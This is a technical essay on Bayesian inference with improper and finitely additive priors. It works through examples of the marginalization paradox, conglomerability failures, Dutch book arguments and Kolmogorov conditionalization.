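A gambler who buys tickets on "the path grew" from the statistician with this proper prior still expects to gain 1/2 if the starting path is non-empty and shorter than M − 1. But if its length is M − 1 or M, the gambler expects to lose 1/16. The prior gives these two lengths a total probability of about 8/9, so the average profit is 1/9 × 1/2 − 8/9 × 1/16 = 0.

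Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that no proper prior can do better in Flatland. They measure the distance between two posteriors by the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and average this distance over the data distribution implied by the proper prior. Under any proper prior, the overall probability of growth is at least 3/4. Averaging the flat prior's posterior probability of growth over the same data gives at most 1/4, so the two posteriors differ by at least 1/2 on average. The same argument gives a positive minimum distance for every strongly inconsistent prior. But for the normal mean, the average distance shrinks to zero as the range widens, because the posteriors differ noticeably only for data near the ends of the range.

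Passing this stronger test doesn't guarantee complete agreement. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié consider a normal mean θ with prior weight 1 + e^θ and a single observation x with variance 1. Under the model, x is less than θ with probability 1/2 for every θ. The posterior probability that x is less than θ is above 1/2 for every x, at about 0.71 when x is 0 and 0.50003 when x is −10. Yet the prior is the limit, in the stronger sense, of proper priors on ranges that extend much further below 0 than above it. The convergence fails for ranges symmetrical about 0. They call the disagreement between the model and the posterior weak inconsistency. A gambler can make an expected profit for every θ, but that profit has no positive lower bound across values of θ.

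Proper priors can also have a finitely additive limit, which the improper limit does not determine. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié illustrate this with beta distributions, a standard family of priors for an unknown chance p between 0 and 1. As their two parameters, a and b, shrink to zero, these priors approach the improper prior with weight 1/(p(1 − p)), whatever the ratio of a to b. This improper prior gives an estimate of 0.3 after three successes and seven failures, but it does not determine the price, before those trials, of a ticket on "p is above 0.5". Nearly all the mass of the proper priors moves to the ends of the range, and the share near 1 is a/(a + b). The limiting price of the ticket is therefore 1/2 if a equals b and 2/3 if a is twice b.

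In practice, a proper prior may offer less protection than the theorems suggest. Suppose a statistician expects Flatland's path to have at most a few hundred thousand symbols, and sets the maximum length M at several million to be safe. As Druilhet points out, the posterior probability of growth will then be 1/4 for every path the statistician expects to see. The prior is proper and cannot be strongly inconsistent, but the gambler will still win if the statistician's informal expectations are correct. The protection therefore depends on whether the statistician believes the prior's prediction that the path will almost certainly be close to the maximum length.

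### Predicting the next observation

Some methods avoid priors on parameters and assign probabilities directly to the next observation. Bruce Hill's rule, which generalises a proposal by Jeffreys, uses only the order of the data. The n values seen so far divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and the next value has probability 1/(n + 1) of falling into each gap under the rule. After 19 measurements, for example, the next one has a 1/20 chance of being the largest so far.

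*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) connects this rule to conformal prediction, a popular method for attaching ranges to machine-learning predictions. It ranks each possible new value against past data, usually by the size of the model's error, and keeps the values whose rank is not too extreme. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability, a 95 per cent range will contain the next value at least 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee requires no prior and no further assumptions about the distribution.

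Hill's probabilities cause a problem if we treat them as an agent's credences after every possible set of observations. Datta and colleagues report a theorem by David Lane and William Sudderth that any exchangeable, finitely additive probability that follows Hill's rule at every sample size fails conglomerability. They apply the theorem to conformal prediction without explanatory variables, where the prediction ranges are made up of Hill's gaps. They also show that no countably additive exchangeable probability follows the rule at every sample size.

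Assuming no two values are equal, the conflict appears after one observation. Whatever the first value is, the second is equally likely to be higher or lower.

1. Take any threshold, such as 100. If the agent's credences average correctly over the first value, "the first is above 100 and the second is higher still" has half the probability of "the first is above 100".
2. By exchangeability, "the second is above 100 and the first is higher still" has the same probability.
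3. In both cases both values are above 100, and together the two cases have the full probability of "the first is above 100". The agent is therefore certain that 100 will not separate the two values.
4. The same is true of every other threshold. But the values differ, so some fraction must lie between them.

We can list all the fractions and label each pair of values with the first fraction on the list that lies between them. The agent gives every label credence 0, yet exactly one label must apply. The agent is therefore like someone who thinks an infinite lottery is fair, and the same bookmaker can collect a ticket on every label for free. If the credences do not average correctly in step 1, conglomerability has already failed.

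Datta and colleagues stress that this does not affect the coverage guarantee. Conformal prediction produces a range, and there are credences to exploit only if someone adds the assumption that each gap has probability 1/(n + 1) given the actual data. They recommend using such ranges as a final check on a countably additive model, and using the model itself when later steps require updating or combining probabilities.

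*Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* (2026) treats Hill's rule more favourably, as a foundation for posterior inference, and extends it to several variables. An agent can follow the rule from one observation to the next and stay countably additive if it also specifies a countably additive distribution within each gap. But its credences about the whole sequence then can't be exchangeable, so it must treat the order of the observations as informative even when it has no reason to.

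## The marginalization paradox

An improper prior can also lead two statisticians to different answers when they appear to be using the same evidence. Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published the first examples in 1972. In *Marginalization paradoxes in Bayesian and structural inference* (1973), Dawid, Stone and Zidek found the same pattern in a range of routine statistical problems and concluded that it could not occur with proper priors. The paradox is named after marginalizing, which means summing a probability over all values of a quantity that is not of interest.

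In these problems, the unknown has a part of interest, ζ, and a nuisance part, η. The data include a statistic z whose distribution depends on ζ but not on η. Alma and Zoe, whom the original papers call B₁ and B₂, both want to estimate ζ.

- Alma uses all the data and an improper prior for ζ and η, then marginalizes over η. Her posterior for ζ turns out to depend on the data only through z.
- Zoe sees only z. She needs a prior for ζ but none for η.

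In these problems, no prior for ζ gives Zoe the same answer as Alma. We would expect some prior to do so, since Alma's answer depends only on z.

### Two lifetimes on an uncalibrated clock

Suppose a clock of unknown speed records the lifetimes of two components, X and Y. Both lifetimes follow exponential distributions, the standard model for waiting times. In the clock's units, X has rate ηζ and Y has rate η, so their means are 1/(ηζ) and 1/η, and the ratio of Y's mean to X's is ζ whatever the clock's speed. Alma and Zoe share a proper prior π(ζ) but know almost nothing about η, so Alma gives it a flat weight over all positive numbers. The statistic z is y/x, the ratio of the recorded lifetimes.

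Given ζ and η, the density of the data is ζη²e^(−η(ζx + y)). Since y = zx, the exponent is −ηx(ζ + z). Alma integrates over η:

∫ ζη²e^(−ηx(ζ + z)) dη = 2ζ/(x³(ζ + z)³).

The factor 2/x³ is the same for every ζ, so it cancels. Her posterior is proportional to π(ζ)ζ/(ζ + z)³.

Zoe starts from the density of z, which is ζ/(ζ + z)² for every η. Her posterior is proportional to π(ζ)ζ/(ζ + z)².

For example, suppose ζ is either 1 or 2, with probability 1/2 each, and z turns out to be 1. Alma's formula gives the two values weights of 1/8 and 2/27, so her probability for ζ = 2 is 16/43, or about 0.372. Zoe's weights are 1/4 and 2/9, which give 8/17, or about 0.471. Alma's probability is lower for every z, but the gap narrows as z grows.

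| z | Zoe's probability for ζ = 2 | Alma's probability for ζ = 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.372 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.662 | 0.660 | 0.002 |

Zoe can't match Alma by changing her prior. Her prior odds on ζ = 2 would have to be (1 + z)/(2 + z) to 1, which is about 1/2 when z is close to 0, 2/3 when z is 1, and nearly 1 when z is large. She would therefore need a different prior for each value of z.

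The conflict disappears if Alma gives η the weight 1/η. Her integral then has η in place of η² and equals ζ/(x²(ζ + z)²), so her posterior matches Zoe's. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* also finds no paradox in this example when the scale has the appropriate weight.

Changing the clock's units does not affect the weight 1/η, just as a change of units did not affect 1/θ in Heath and Sudderth's example of uniform data. The flat weight favours high rates so strongly that any reading Alma sees looks surprisingly long. For a given z, a long x is evidence against a large ζ, so she always lowers her probability for ζ = 2.

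### Turning the gap into a sure loss

We can turn this disagreement between two people into a conflict between Alma's own prices before and after the data. Before anyone reads the clock, she gives ζ = 2 a probability of 1/2. She also accepts the model's distribution for z, which is the same for every η. Together these fix a probability for every combination of ζ and z and imply Zoe's formula.

A bookmaker therefore offers Alma a ticket that pays 1 if ζ = 2, at a price set by Zoe's formula once z is known. Alma considers this fair. After she has seen both readings, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at her new price. If z is 1, she has paid 0.471 and receives 0.372. She loses money whatever the values of x, y and ζ, but the gap between the two prices shrinks as z grows, so the loss has no positive lower bound and de Finetti's test would not count it.

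One more bet guarantees a minimum loss. The chance that z is at most 1 is 1/2 if ζ = 1 and 1/3 if ζ = 2, so Alma gives it a probability of 5/12. Before the clock is read, the bookmaker offers her a bet that pays her 0.07 if z is at most 1 and costs her 0.05 if it is larger. This is fair by her probabilities, since 5 × 0.07 = 7 × 0.05. If z is at most 1, she loses at least 0.098 on the ticket and wins back only 0.07. If z is larger, she loses 0.05 plus the gap. Her total loss is always more than 0.028. With a side bet whose payoff varies continuously with z, the bookmaker can make the loss about 0.079 in every case, which is the average gap under Alma's initial probabilities.

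A gambler who can bet only after seeing the data can also expect a profit. He buys one ticket on ζ = 2 from Alma when z is at most 2 and sells her 1.3 tickets when z is larger, both at her price. His expected profit is about 0.056 if ζ is 2 and 0.035 if ζ is 1, whatever η is. Alma's posterior is therefore incoherent in Heath and Sudderth's sense.

In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, Stone, Dawid and Zidek offered to make bets of this kind. They proposed to draw ζ from an agreed prior by computer, draw z from the model, and bet repeatedly at Alma's posterior prices. In the two-value example, someone who bought a thousand one-dollar tickets on ζ = 2 from her could expect to gain about $79.

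### Does Alma know something that Zoe does not?

*Paradoxes of Probability Theory* gives Jaynes's reply that Alma and Zoe are solving different problems. Alma has prior information about η and Zoe does not use any, so their disagreement is no more surprising than it would be if they had seen different data.

Information about η can affect inferences about ζ. If Alma knew that η was 1, she could compare x directly with its expected size. With z = 1, her probability for ζ = 2 would then be 0.64 if x were 0.1 but 0.09 if x were 3. Jaynes makes the same point with a series of exponential readings whose mean changes by a known factor at an unknown time. Anyone who knows the original mean can use the readings themselves, as well as their ratios, to locate the change.

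Jaynes also shows that in this problem Alma's posterior depends on the ratios alone only if her weight for η is a power of η. Every such weight is improper, so with a proper prior for η her posterior always depends on the size of the readings too. He credits the statistician D. A. S. Fraser with recognizing in 1973 that the conflict then disappears because Zoe can no longer use her shortcut, not because she and Alma come to agree. Jaynes presented this as a refutation of Dawid and colleagues' claim about proper priors. For the exponential example, however, it explains why their claim is true, since the paradox requires Alma's posterior to depend on the ratios alone and a proper prior rules that out.

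Jaynes's reply also fails to explain why Alma's price always falls. With a proper prior for η, learning x as well as z would raise her price in some cases and lower it in others, and her average price given z = 1 would be 8/17. Under the flat weight, her price falls to 16/43 whatever x is, so she can predict the fall before she learns x. She is like the agent in Dubins's example, who becomes certain of the coin lottery whatever number appears on the screen.

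Jaynes used the paradox to identify priors that express complete ignorance about a parameter. He argued that a prior on η must do so if adding η to the problem with that prior leaves the inference about ζ unchanged. In the exponential example, this criterion selects the weight 1/η, which Jeffreys had already recommended for unknown scales.

### Agreement can be the wrong goal

Another of Stone and Dawid's examples shows a difficulty with Jaynes's criterion. The data are two or more measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the quantity of interest is μ/σ. Alma uses Jeffreys's prior, which is flat in μ and has density proportional to 1/σ. Her posterior for μ/σ depends only on r, the sum of the measurements divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The distribution of r depends only on μ/σ. But no prior density for μ/σ, proper or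 improper, gives Zoe the same posterior.

Jaynes thought that no prior could bring Alma and Zoe into agreement here. He concluded that even knowing σ exists is relevant information, which Zoe ignores. But *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* notes that the anomaly disappears if Alma uses the weight 1/σ² instead of 1/σ. Her posterior for μ/σ then matches the one Zoe gets from a flat prior.

The change protects Alma from the paradox but lets a gambler exploit her. In Buehler and Feddersen's example, the model and the posterior based on 1/σ both give a probability of 0.50 that μ lies between two measurements. With the weight 1/σ², Alma's posterior for μ has density proportional to (1 + t²)^(−3/2), where t is the distance from the midpoint of the measurements divided by half the distance between them. She therefore assigns a probability of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to μ lying between the measurements,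 where t is between −1 and 1. If a gambler sells Alma tickets for 0.71 that pay 1 when μ lies there, he can expect to gain 0.21 on each, whatever μ and σ are.

Heath and Sudderth proved that the posterior based on 1/σ is coherent, so in this example a gambler can exploit Alma when she agrees with Zoe but not when she disagrees. Thus, Alma's failure to match any of Zoe's posteriors is not enough to show that a gambler can exploit her.

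In *Bayes Theorem for Improper Priors*, Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2007) discuss a similar case, in which the unknown is the correlation between two normally distributed quantities. One standard improper prior gives a posterior that depends only on the sample correlation, but no prior for the correlation alone can reproduce this posterior. The posterior's ranges are exact confidence intervals, so a 95 per cent range will contain the true correlation in 95 per cent of samples, whatever that correlation is. Taraldsen and Lindqvist consider this posterior a natural choice despite the paradox.

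### Lindley's retraction and Rényi's axioms

Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, had based his textbook on Alfréd Rényi's axioms, which allow infinite total weight. When he discussed the 1973 paper, he called the paradoxes "too serious to be ignored" and retracted the ideas in his book. Jaynes complained that Lindley had confessed to errors he had not made. *On Bayes’ theorem for improper mixtures* (2011) develops its own interpretation of improper priors but accepts Lindley's point that strict adherence to the rules of probability requires proper ones.

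Later defenders of improper priors have tried to find an error in the calculations, mainly by using σ-finiteness. A weighting is σ-finite if we can divide its range into countably many pieces of finite weight. The flat weight on a line is σ-finite because we can divide the line into pieces of length 1. But Alma's prior does not give z a σ-finite weight. In the two-value example, each unit of η contributes 5/12 to the weight of "z is at most 1", and there are infinitely many units, so the total is infinite. Every other range of z also has infinite weight, so it is not clear what conditioning on z alone would mean.

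In 1997 Joseph Chang and David Pollard used this to defend Alma. They could justify her posterior rigorously because the data x and z together have a σ-finite weight, but they couldn't justify Zoe's in the same way, and they called this a flaw in the paradox. Stone, Dawid and Zidek answered that Zoe doesn't need a justification based on Alma's prior, because she starts with z, whose distribution is known given ζ, and a proper prior for ζ. Alma then adds η with a casually chosen weight, and they thought it perverse to let that choice undermine a well-founded prior for ζ.

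They accepted that Chang and Pollard's warning applies to someone who starts with a single improper weighting of both unknowns. Such a weighting does not determine a prior for ζ. In the two-value example, we can describe the same weighting using the rate of X, ηζ, instead of η. It is flat in that rate too, but now gives ζ = 1 twice as much weight as ζ = 2. If Alma reads her initial probability for ζ = 2 from this description, it is 1/3, and she can still be exploited. When z is 1, Zoe's formula now gives 4/13, or about 0.308, while Alma's posterior is still 0.372. Alma's posterior is now higher than Zoe's for every z, so the bookmaker profits by reversing the trades.

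Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, argues that Alma goes wrong in her last step. Her posterior given x and z does not depend on x, so she assumes that it is also the posterior given z alone. Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1996), in *Critique of ET Jaynes's "Paradoxes of probability theory"*, defended this step as a "reduction principle": if a method's answer depends only on part of the data, applying the method to that part should give the same answer. Wallstrom accepts the principle for genuine inferences but shows that here the step amounts to cancelling an infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction. He compares giving up improper priors for this reason to giving up infinity because it does not obey the laws of arithmetic.

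This removes the contradiction between two posteriors given z, but it does not stop the bookmaker. The bookmaker buys the ticket back from Alma after she has seen both x and y, when she uses her posterior given all the data and does not need the reduction principle.

Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2017), in *Improper posteriors are not improper*, argue that Lindley's original position was correct. In Rényi's theory, conditional probabilities are basic, and an agent can have them without having unconditional probabilities. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, apply this theory to the exponential example. The posterior for ζ is Zoe's given z and any value of η, and Alma's given z and any value of x. With a proper prior, each of these would also have to be the posterior given z alone. That rule can fail when the weight of z is not σ-finite, so the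 theory contains no contradiction.

An agent who follows this theory can still be exploited through a book of conditional bets. When z is 1, the agent's probability for ζ = 2 is 8/17 given every η but 16/43 given every x. A bookmaker can divide the possible values of η into intervals of length 1, each with finite weight. For each interval, he sells the agent a ticket on ζ = 2 at the price in Zoe's formula, void unless η is in that interval. Each bet is fair under Rényi's theory. Exactly one ticket takes effect, and the bookmaker buys it back once the agent has seen x and y. The agent can avoid the loss by refusing to accept the complete list, as de Finetti would advise, or by declining to quote an overall price for ζ = 2, as Bartha's lottery player declines to price a single ticket.

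Lindqvist and Taraldsen (*On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, 2017) also doubt that the weight 1/η resolves the paradox. The weight of z is still not σ-finite, so they think the agreement between Alma and Zoe is more like a coincidence. But they find that if ζ has the improper weight 1/ζ as well, the posterior is z/(ζ + z)², which is also the best distribution for ζ by the standards of confidence intervals. It gives a probability of 1/2 that ζ is less than z, which matches the probability under the model for every fixed ζ.

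If we keep the weight 1/ζ but return to a flat weight for η, the posterior becomes 2z²/(ζ + z)³, and the probability that ζ is less than z rises to 3/4 for every set of data. The model's probability is still 1/2. A gambler therefore expects to gain 0.25 on every ticket he sells at the posterior price, whatever ζ and η are. The weight 1/η prevents this loss, so it does more than make the formulas agree.

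### Two kinds of limit

Jaynes and his critics agreed that an improper prior makes sense only as a limit of proper ones. *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (Wallstrom, 2007) traces their dispute to different ideas of a limit. Jaynes used the weaker sense of approximation, which holds the data fixed and which Wallstrom calls a pointwise limit. Stone required the stronger sense, which Wallstrom calls a probability limit and which averages over the data that each proper prior predicts. Approximation in this stronger sense fails in Flatland.

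Wallstrom illustrates the difference with an example of Stone's. An observation x is normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and θ has the improper weight e^θ. Near 0, a normal prior with mean 100 and variance 100 approximates this weight. If x is 0, the posterior mean of θ is about 0.99, close to the 1 that Bayes's formula gives with the improper weight. But under this prior, x will probably be somewhere near 100. If x is 100, the posterior mean is 100, while the improper weight gives 101. As we increase the mean and variance of the prior together, the pointwise limit of the posterior is centred on x + 1 and the probability limit is centred on x, so the probability limit does not obey Bayes's formula with the improper weight.

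The same distinction applies to Alma's flat weight. Stone, Dawid and Zidek replace it with an exponential prior for η, which has density λe^(−λη) and approaches a flat weight as λ shrinks. Alma's posterior then approaches the flat weight's answer for any fixed x, but not for the readings she should expect. If z is 1, her probability for ζ = 2 now depends on how x compares with λ. It is close to 2/3 if x is much smaller than λ, about 0.46 if x equals λ, and 0.38 if x is ten times λ. It approaches the flat weight's 0.372 only as x becomes much larger than λ. Given z = 1, the chance that x is more than ten times λ is only about 8 per cent, however small λ is, because the proper prior predicts smaller readings as λ shrinks.

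Lindqvist and Taraldsen find the same dependence on x when η has a uniform prior between 0 and 500. In the two-value example with z = 1, Alma's probability for ζ = 2 is 0.372 if x is 1 but about 0.585 if x is 0.001. Under this prior, x would be 1 or more only about three times in two thousand. They connect this with Hirotugu Akaike's 1980 argument that an improper prior is better described as a limit of proper priors that we adjust to the data. A person who has seen x = 1 can always choose a ceiling for η high enough to justify the flat weight's answer. But a prior chosen after seeing the data does not express what the person believed beforehand, so it can't justify the prices they quoted then.

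The weight 1/η passes Stone's test. A gamma prior on η with density proportional to η^(λ − 1)e^(−λη) approaches 1/η as λ shrinks. With λ at 0.01 and z at 1, x is more than ten times λ about 98 per cent of the time, and in those cases Alma's probability for ζ = 2 is within 0.007 of Zoe's 8/17. As λ shrinks further, the two posteriors converge for almost all the data that the prior predicts.

Wallstrom proved that if Alma's posterior for all the unknowns is a probability limit, so is her marginal posterior for ζ. This explains why she can be safe in the μ/σ example even though no prior density gives Zoe the same answer. The weight 1/σ gives Alma a posterior that is a probability limit, and such a limit does not have to obey Bayes's formula when we reduce the data to r.

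However, many standard problems have no suitable probability limit. Wallstrom cites Stone's result that in problems with a group structure, a formal posterior can be a probability limit only if the group is amenable and the prior is an invariant one called the right Haar measure. Groups of shifts and changes of scale are amenable, but the group of all linear changes of coordinates is not. Wallstrom therefore thinks probability limits rescue only a limited range of applications of objective Bayesian methods, which derive priors from ignorance alone.

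### Finitely additive priors

William Sudderth replied to the paradox in 1980 by replacing improper priors with finitely additive ones. If Alma's posterior is coherent, the averaging condition in Heath and Sudderth's theorem holds for every bounded payoff, including those that depend only on ζ and z. Averaging such a payoff requires only the model's distribution of z given ζ and Alma's posterior for ζ given z. Her posterior is therefore also a coherent answer to Zoe's problem, based on the same finitely additive prior for ζ.

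In the μ/σ example, Zoe could not find a suitable prior because she considered only priors with a density. The finitely additive prior gives probability 0 to every bounded range of μ/σ, so no density can describe it. If Zoe adopts this prior, she can have the same posterior as Alma.

This does not help Alma in the exponential example when ζ is either 1 or 2. With only two possible values, a finitely additive prior for ζ is an ordinary pair of probabilities, and no pair leads Zoe to Alma's answer for every z. So no finitely additive prior supports the posterior Alma gets from the flat weight on η, which is why the gambler can expect a profit. Finitely additive priors therefore distinguish the two examples correctly, but to be coherent in the μ/σ example, Alma must still be certain beforehand that μ is enormous compared with σ.

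## Whether countable additivity is enough

Countable additivity is the obvious remedy, since it excludes the fair lottery, Dubins's example and every other failure of conglomerability in a countable partition. Writers often omit the restriction to countable partitions. Pruss (2012), for example, says it is well known that countable additivity entails conglomerability. He was discussing partitions whose cells all have positive probability, and he is right about those, because countable additivity makes an event's probability the sum of the probabilities of its parts in each cell.

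The cells of an uncountable partition can't all have positive probability, because uncountably many positive numbers never have a finite sum. If a dart lands on a board and the cells are the board's vertical lines, each line may have probability 0, so summing over the lines can't recover the agent's unconditional credences. Conglomerability then depends on how the agent assigns credences conditional on events with probability 0. If the agent specifies them directly, as de Finetti and Dubins proposed, countable additivity doesn't guarantee conglomerability.

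### A line and a point

Gretel's credences about where a dart will land on a square board are countably additive and spread evenly over its area. Arntzenius and colleagues also assume that if she learned the dart had landed either on a certain vertical line or at a certain point off it, her credence in the point would be below 0.999. This assumption is mild, because the line contains infinitely many points and she has no reason to favour the one outside it. The failure follows in four steps.

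1. Divide the board into more than 1,000 vertical strips. Gretel's credence in at least one of them, R, is below 0.001.
2. There are as many vertical lines in R as there are points outside R, because a square has no more points than an interval. We can therefore pair each line in R with one point outside it, leaving nothing over.
3. Let each line and its partner form one cell. The dart must land in exactly one cell.
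4. Given any cell, Gretel's credence in the point is below 0.999, so her credence in the line, and therefore in R, is above 0.001. But her overall credence in R is below 0.001.

The proof works for any number below 1 in place of 0.999, and the gap can be much larger. Suppose R is the left third of the board and Gretel considers all the points in a cell equally likely. Each point then has credence 0, so she is certain that the dart is on the cell's line. Her credence in R is 1/3 now and would rise to 1 whichever cell she learned. If someone instead paired each line in the other two thirds with a point in R, her credence in R would fall to 0. As in the regrouped lottery, the person who chooses the grouping can determine her later credence in R.

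Arntzenius and colleagues base their betting argument on the same credences as in Gretel's two-bet loss, 1/3 in R overall and 2/3 in R given any one cell. Here a bookmaker offers Gretel all the bets in advance. One is a bet against R, and for each cell there is a bet on R that is void unless the dart lands in that cell.

| | Dart in R | Dart outside R | Value to Gretel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against R | −$3 | +$2 | $0.33 |
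| Bet on R for the cell that occurs | +$2 | −$3 | $0.33 given that cell |
| Bets on R for all other cells | void | void | |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | |

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a failure in which the cells are the lines of the board. It uses a colouring due to Sierpiński, which requires the Axiom of Choice and the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinity lies between the number of integers and the number of points on a line. Given both, we can order the points of an interval so that each has only countably many before it. We then colour the point with coordinates x and y black if x comes before y in this order, and white otherwise. Every vertical line then has only countably many white points, and every horizontal line only countably many black ones, so Gretel will be certain of black if she learns the vertical line and certain of white if she learns the horizontal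 one.

This is Lévy's two-lottery example with a countably additive distribution along each line. A critic can refuse to assign any credence to "black", because the black region has no defined area. That objection doesn't apply to the line-and-point proof, where R is an ordinary rectangle. Pruss (2015) likewise concludes that no conditional probability is conglomerable under conditions that uniform and bell-shaped distributions intuitively satisfy.

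### Larger infinities

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive*, generalise their 1984 theorem about countable partitions. Let κ be an uncountable cardinal, meaning a size of infinite collection larger than that of the integers. A countably additive probability is κ-additive if combining fewer than κ exclusive null events always gives another null event. They prove that if a probability is not κ-additive, conglomerability fails for its conditional probabilities in some partition with at most κ cells. The theorem assumes the following:

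- The conditional probabilities follow the theory of de Finetti and Dubins.
- The agent has credences about sufficiently many sets.
- κ is not weakly inaccessible. A weakly inaccessible cardinal is too large to reach from smaller ones, either by going to the next size up or by combining fewer than κ smaller collections. The standard axioms of set theory do not prove that any exist.

Under these assumptions, the only credences that are conglomerable in every partition are completely additive, meaning they are concentrated on a countable set of possibilities. An agent who specifies conditional credences directly would have to give up every continuous distribution, including the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on an interval, and hardly anyone accepts that.

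### Kolmogorov's averaging rule

Kolmogorov's theory keeps continuous distributions and conglomerability but changes what a conditional probability is. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, explains it as a plan for learning. The agent will find out, for every event in a certain family, whether that event occurred. The family is closed under "not" and under countable uses of "or". The plan must meet three conditions:

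- Whatever happens, the agent's new credences form a probability.
- The new credences depend only on what the agent has learned.
- For every event A and every event G in the family, the old credence in "A and G" equals the average of the new credence in A over the outcomes in G, weighted by the old credences.

If G is the certain event, the third condition is disintegrability, which implies conglomerability even in uncountable partitions. Countably additive probabilities are therefore always conglomerable under Kolmogorov's theory, where such plans exist, but not always under de Finetti and Dubins's theory.

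Applying Kolmogorov's rule to the dartboard shows the difference. Let R be the left third, and pair each line in R with a point outside it so that strips of equal width are paired with sets of equal area. A strip with a hundredth of R's width has probability 1/300, and the points paired with its lines have probability 2/300. The ratio is the same for every strip, so the averaging rule gives R a probability of 1/3 in almost every cell, which matches its overall probability. The single point in each such cell then has probability 2/3, so if Gretel learns that the dart hit either a certain line or its paired point, she must think the point twice as likely as the entire line.

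The answer also depends on the pairing. Suppose the lines in one half of R are paired with three quarters of the outside area, and the lines in the other half with the remaining quarter. R then has probability 1/4 given any cell from the first half (1/6 against 1/2) and 1/2 given any cell from the second (1/6 against 1/6). Cells from the first half have a total probability of 2/3, so the average is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is again 1/3.

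Gretel's instinct to favour the line is reasonable if we blur the line and the point by the same distance. On a board one metre wide, a blur of a millimetre in every direction turns the line into a strip with an area of 0.002 square metres and the point into a disc of about 0.000003. But the blurred cells no longer cover the board, because about 167 strips fill R while the matching discs cover less than 0.1 per cent of the rest. To cover the whole board, the region around each point must have twice the area of the matching strip, which gives Kolmogorov's 2/3. Gretel's instinct and Kolmogorov's rule are limits of different approximations, and only the one behind Kolmogorov's rule keeps the cells a partition at every stage.

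This dependence on the family of events leads to the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose we choose a point at random on a globe and learn that it lies on a particular great circle through the poles. The probability that the point is within 45 degrees of the equator then depends on how we learned this. If we asked which great circle through the poles the point is on, the probability is about 0.71, the share of the globe's surface that lies within 45 degrees of the equator. If we instead asked how far the point is from the plane of that particular circle, and the answer was zero, the probability is 0.50, because half of the circle lies within 45 degrees of the equator.

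Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, defends this result by comparing it to Frege's puzzles about identity. A person can rationally believe something about the morning star and doubt it about the evening star, although both are Venus. Similarly, how an agent represents an event can rationally affect its credences. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too*, show that the paradox also arises for physical chances, such as those in a projectile's collision with an obstacle, and so is a puzzle for every theory of conditional probability. A follower of Dubins can give the great circle a single conditional distribution, but that distribution will disagree with at least one of the two averages.

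A result about betting also supports Kolmogorov's rule. Rescorla proves that, in the learning situations he considers, following the rule is the only way for a countably additive agent to update and avoid a sure loss. He presents this as a mathematical result and does not argue from it that other ways of updating are irrational.

### Evidence that gets probability zero

The averaging rule can hold even when the agent ignores what it has learned. In *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001) discuss a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The family consists of every countable set of numbers and every set that leaves out only countably many, so each event in it has probability 0 or 1.

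Suppose the agent plans never to change its credences. If G has probability 1, the integral of the agent's unchanged credence in A over G is P(A), which equals the probability of "A and G". If G has probability 0, the integral and the probability of "A and G" are both 0. The plan therefore meets all of Kolmogorov's conditions. But the family includes each single number as an event, so the agent learns exactly which number came up. If the number is 0.3, the agent's credence that it is 0.3 is still 0, and it will give away a ticket that pays 1 if the number is 0.3. No better plan is available, because every plan that meets the conditions agrees with this one except on a set of outcomes with probability 0.

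Seidenfeld and colleagues call a conditional distribution improper if it gives less than probability 1 to an event the agent has learned is true. They argue that such a distribution cannot represent coherent credences. The conditional distribution is also improper for an endless series of fair coin tosses if the family consists of the events that no finite number of tosses can affect. Learning which of these events occurred tells the agent the whole sequence except for finitely many tosses. Only countably many sequences remain possible, and the agent gives them a total credence of 0.

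The problem is limited, however. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if a countable list of events generates the family, and a suitable conditional distribution exists, that distribution is improper with probability 0. This covers the usual way of learning a number, which is to learn whether it is below each fraction. The agent then becomes certain of the right number, which doesn't happen with the other family even though it identifies the number just as exactly. Kolmogorov's theory thus gives sensible results for most measured quantities, but only if the agent describes its evidence in the right way.

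In some cases no plan meets all the conditions. Suppose the agent also has a credence that the number lies in a particular set too irregular to have a length, and will learn the exact number in the usual way. Learning the number should settle whether it is in the set. But the averaging rule would then require that some set with a length differ from this one only by an event of probability zero, and no such set exists.

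Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked*, show that agents who follow Kolmogorov's rule can be Dutch booked if and only if they are "evidentially uncertain". The agent that gives away the ticket on 0.3 is evidentially uncertain because it has learned the number but is not certain of it. Rescorla, in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, extends the study of Dutch books to agents who become certain of something false, a case that earlier results excluded.

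### Where to stop

Easwaran wants a requirement that constrains probabilities on countable partitions but not on uncountable ones. His comparative principle states that no probability function can make every cell of a partition more likely than another does. He uses it to argue against the fair lottery, in which every ticket is less likely to win than in the coin lottery. He adds that if the tickets were scientific hypotheses, changing from the fair lottery's probabilities to the coin lottery's would confirm all of them at once. The principle applies to partitions of every size, but it rules out nothing on uncountable ones because no probability function can give positive probability to uncountably many cells.

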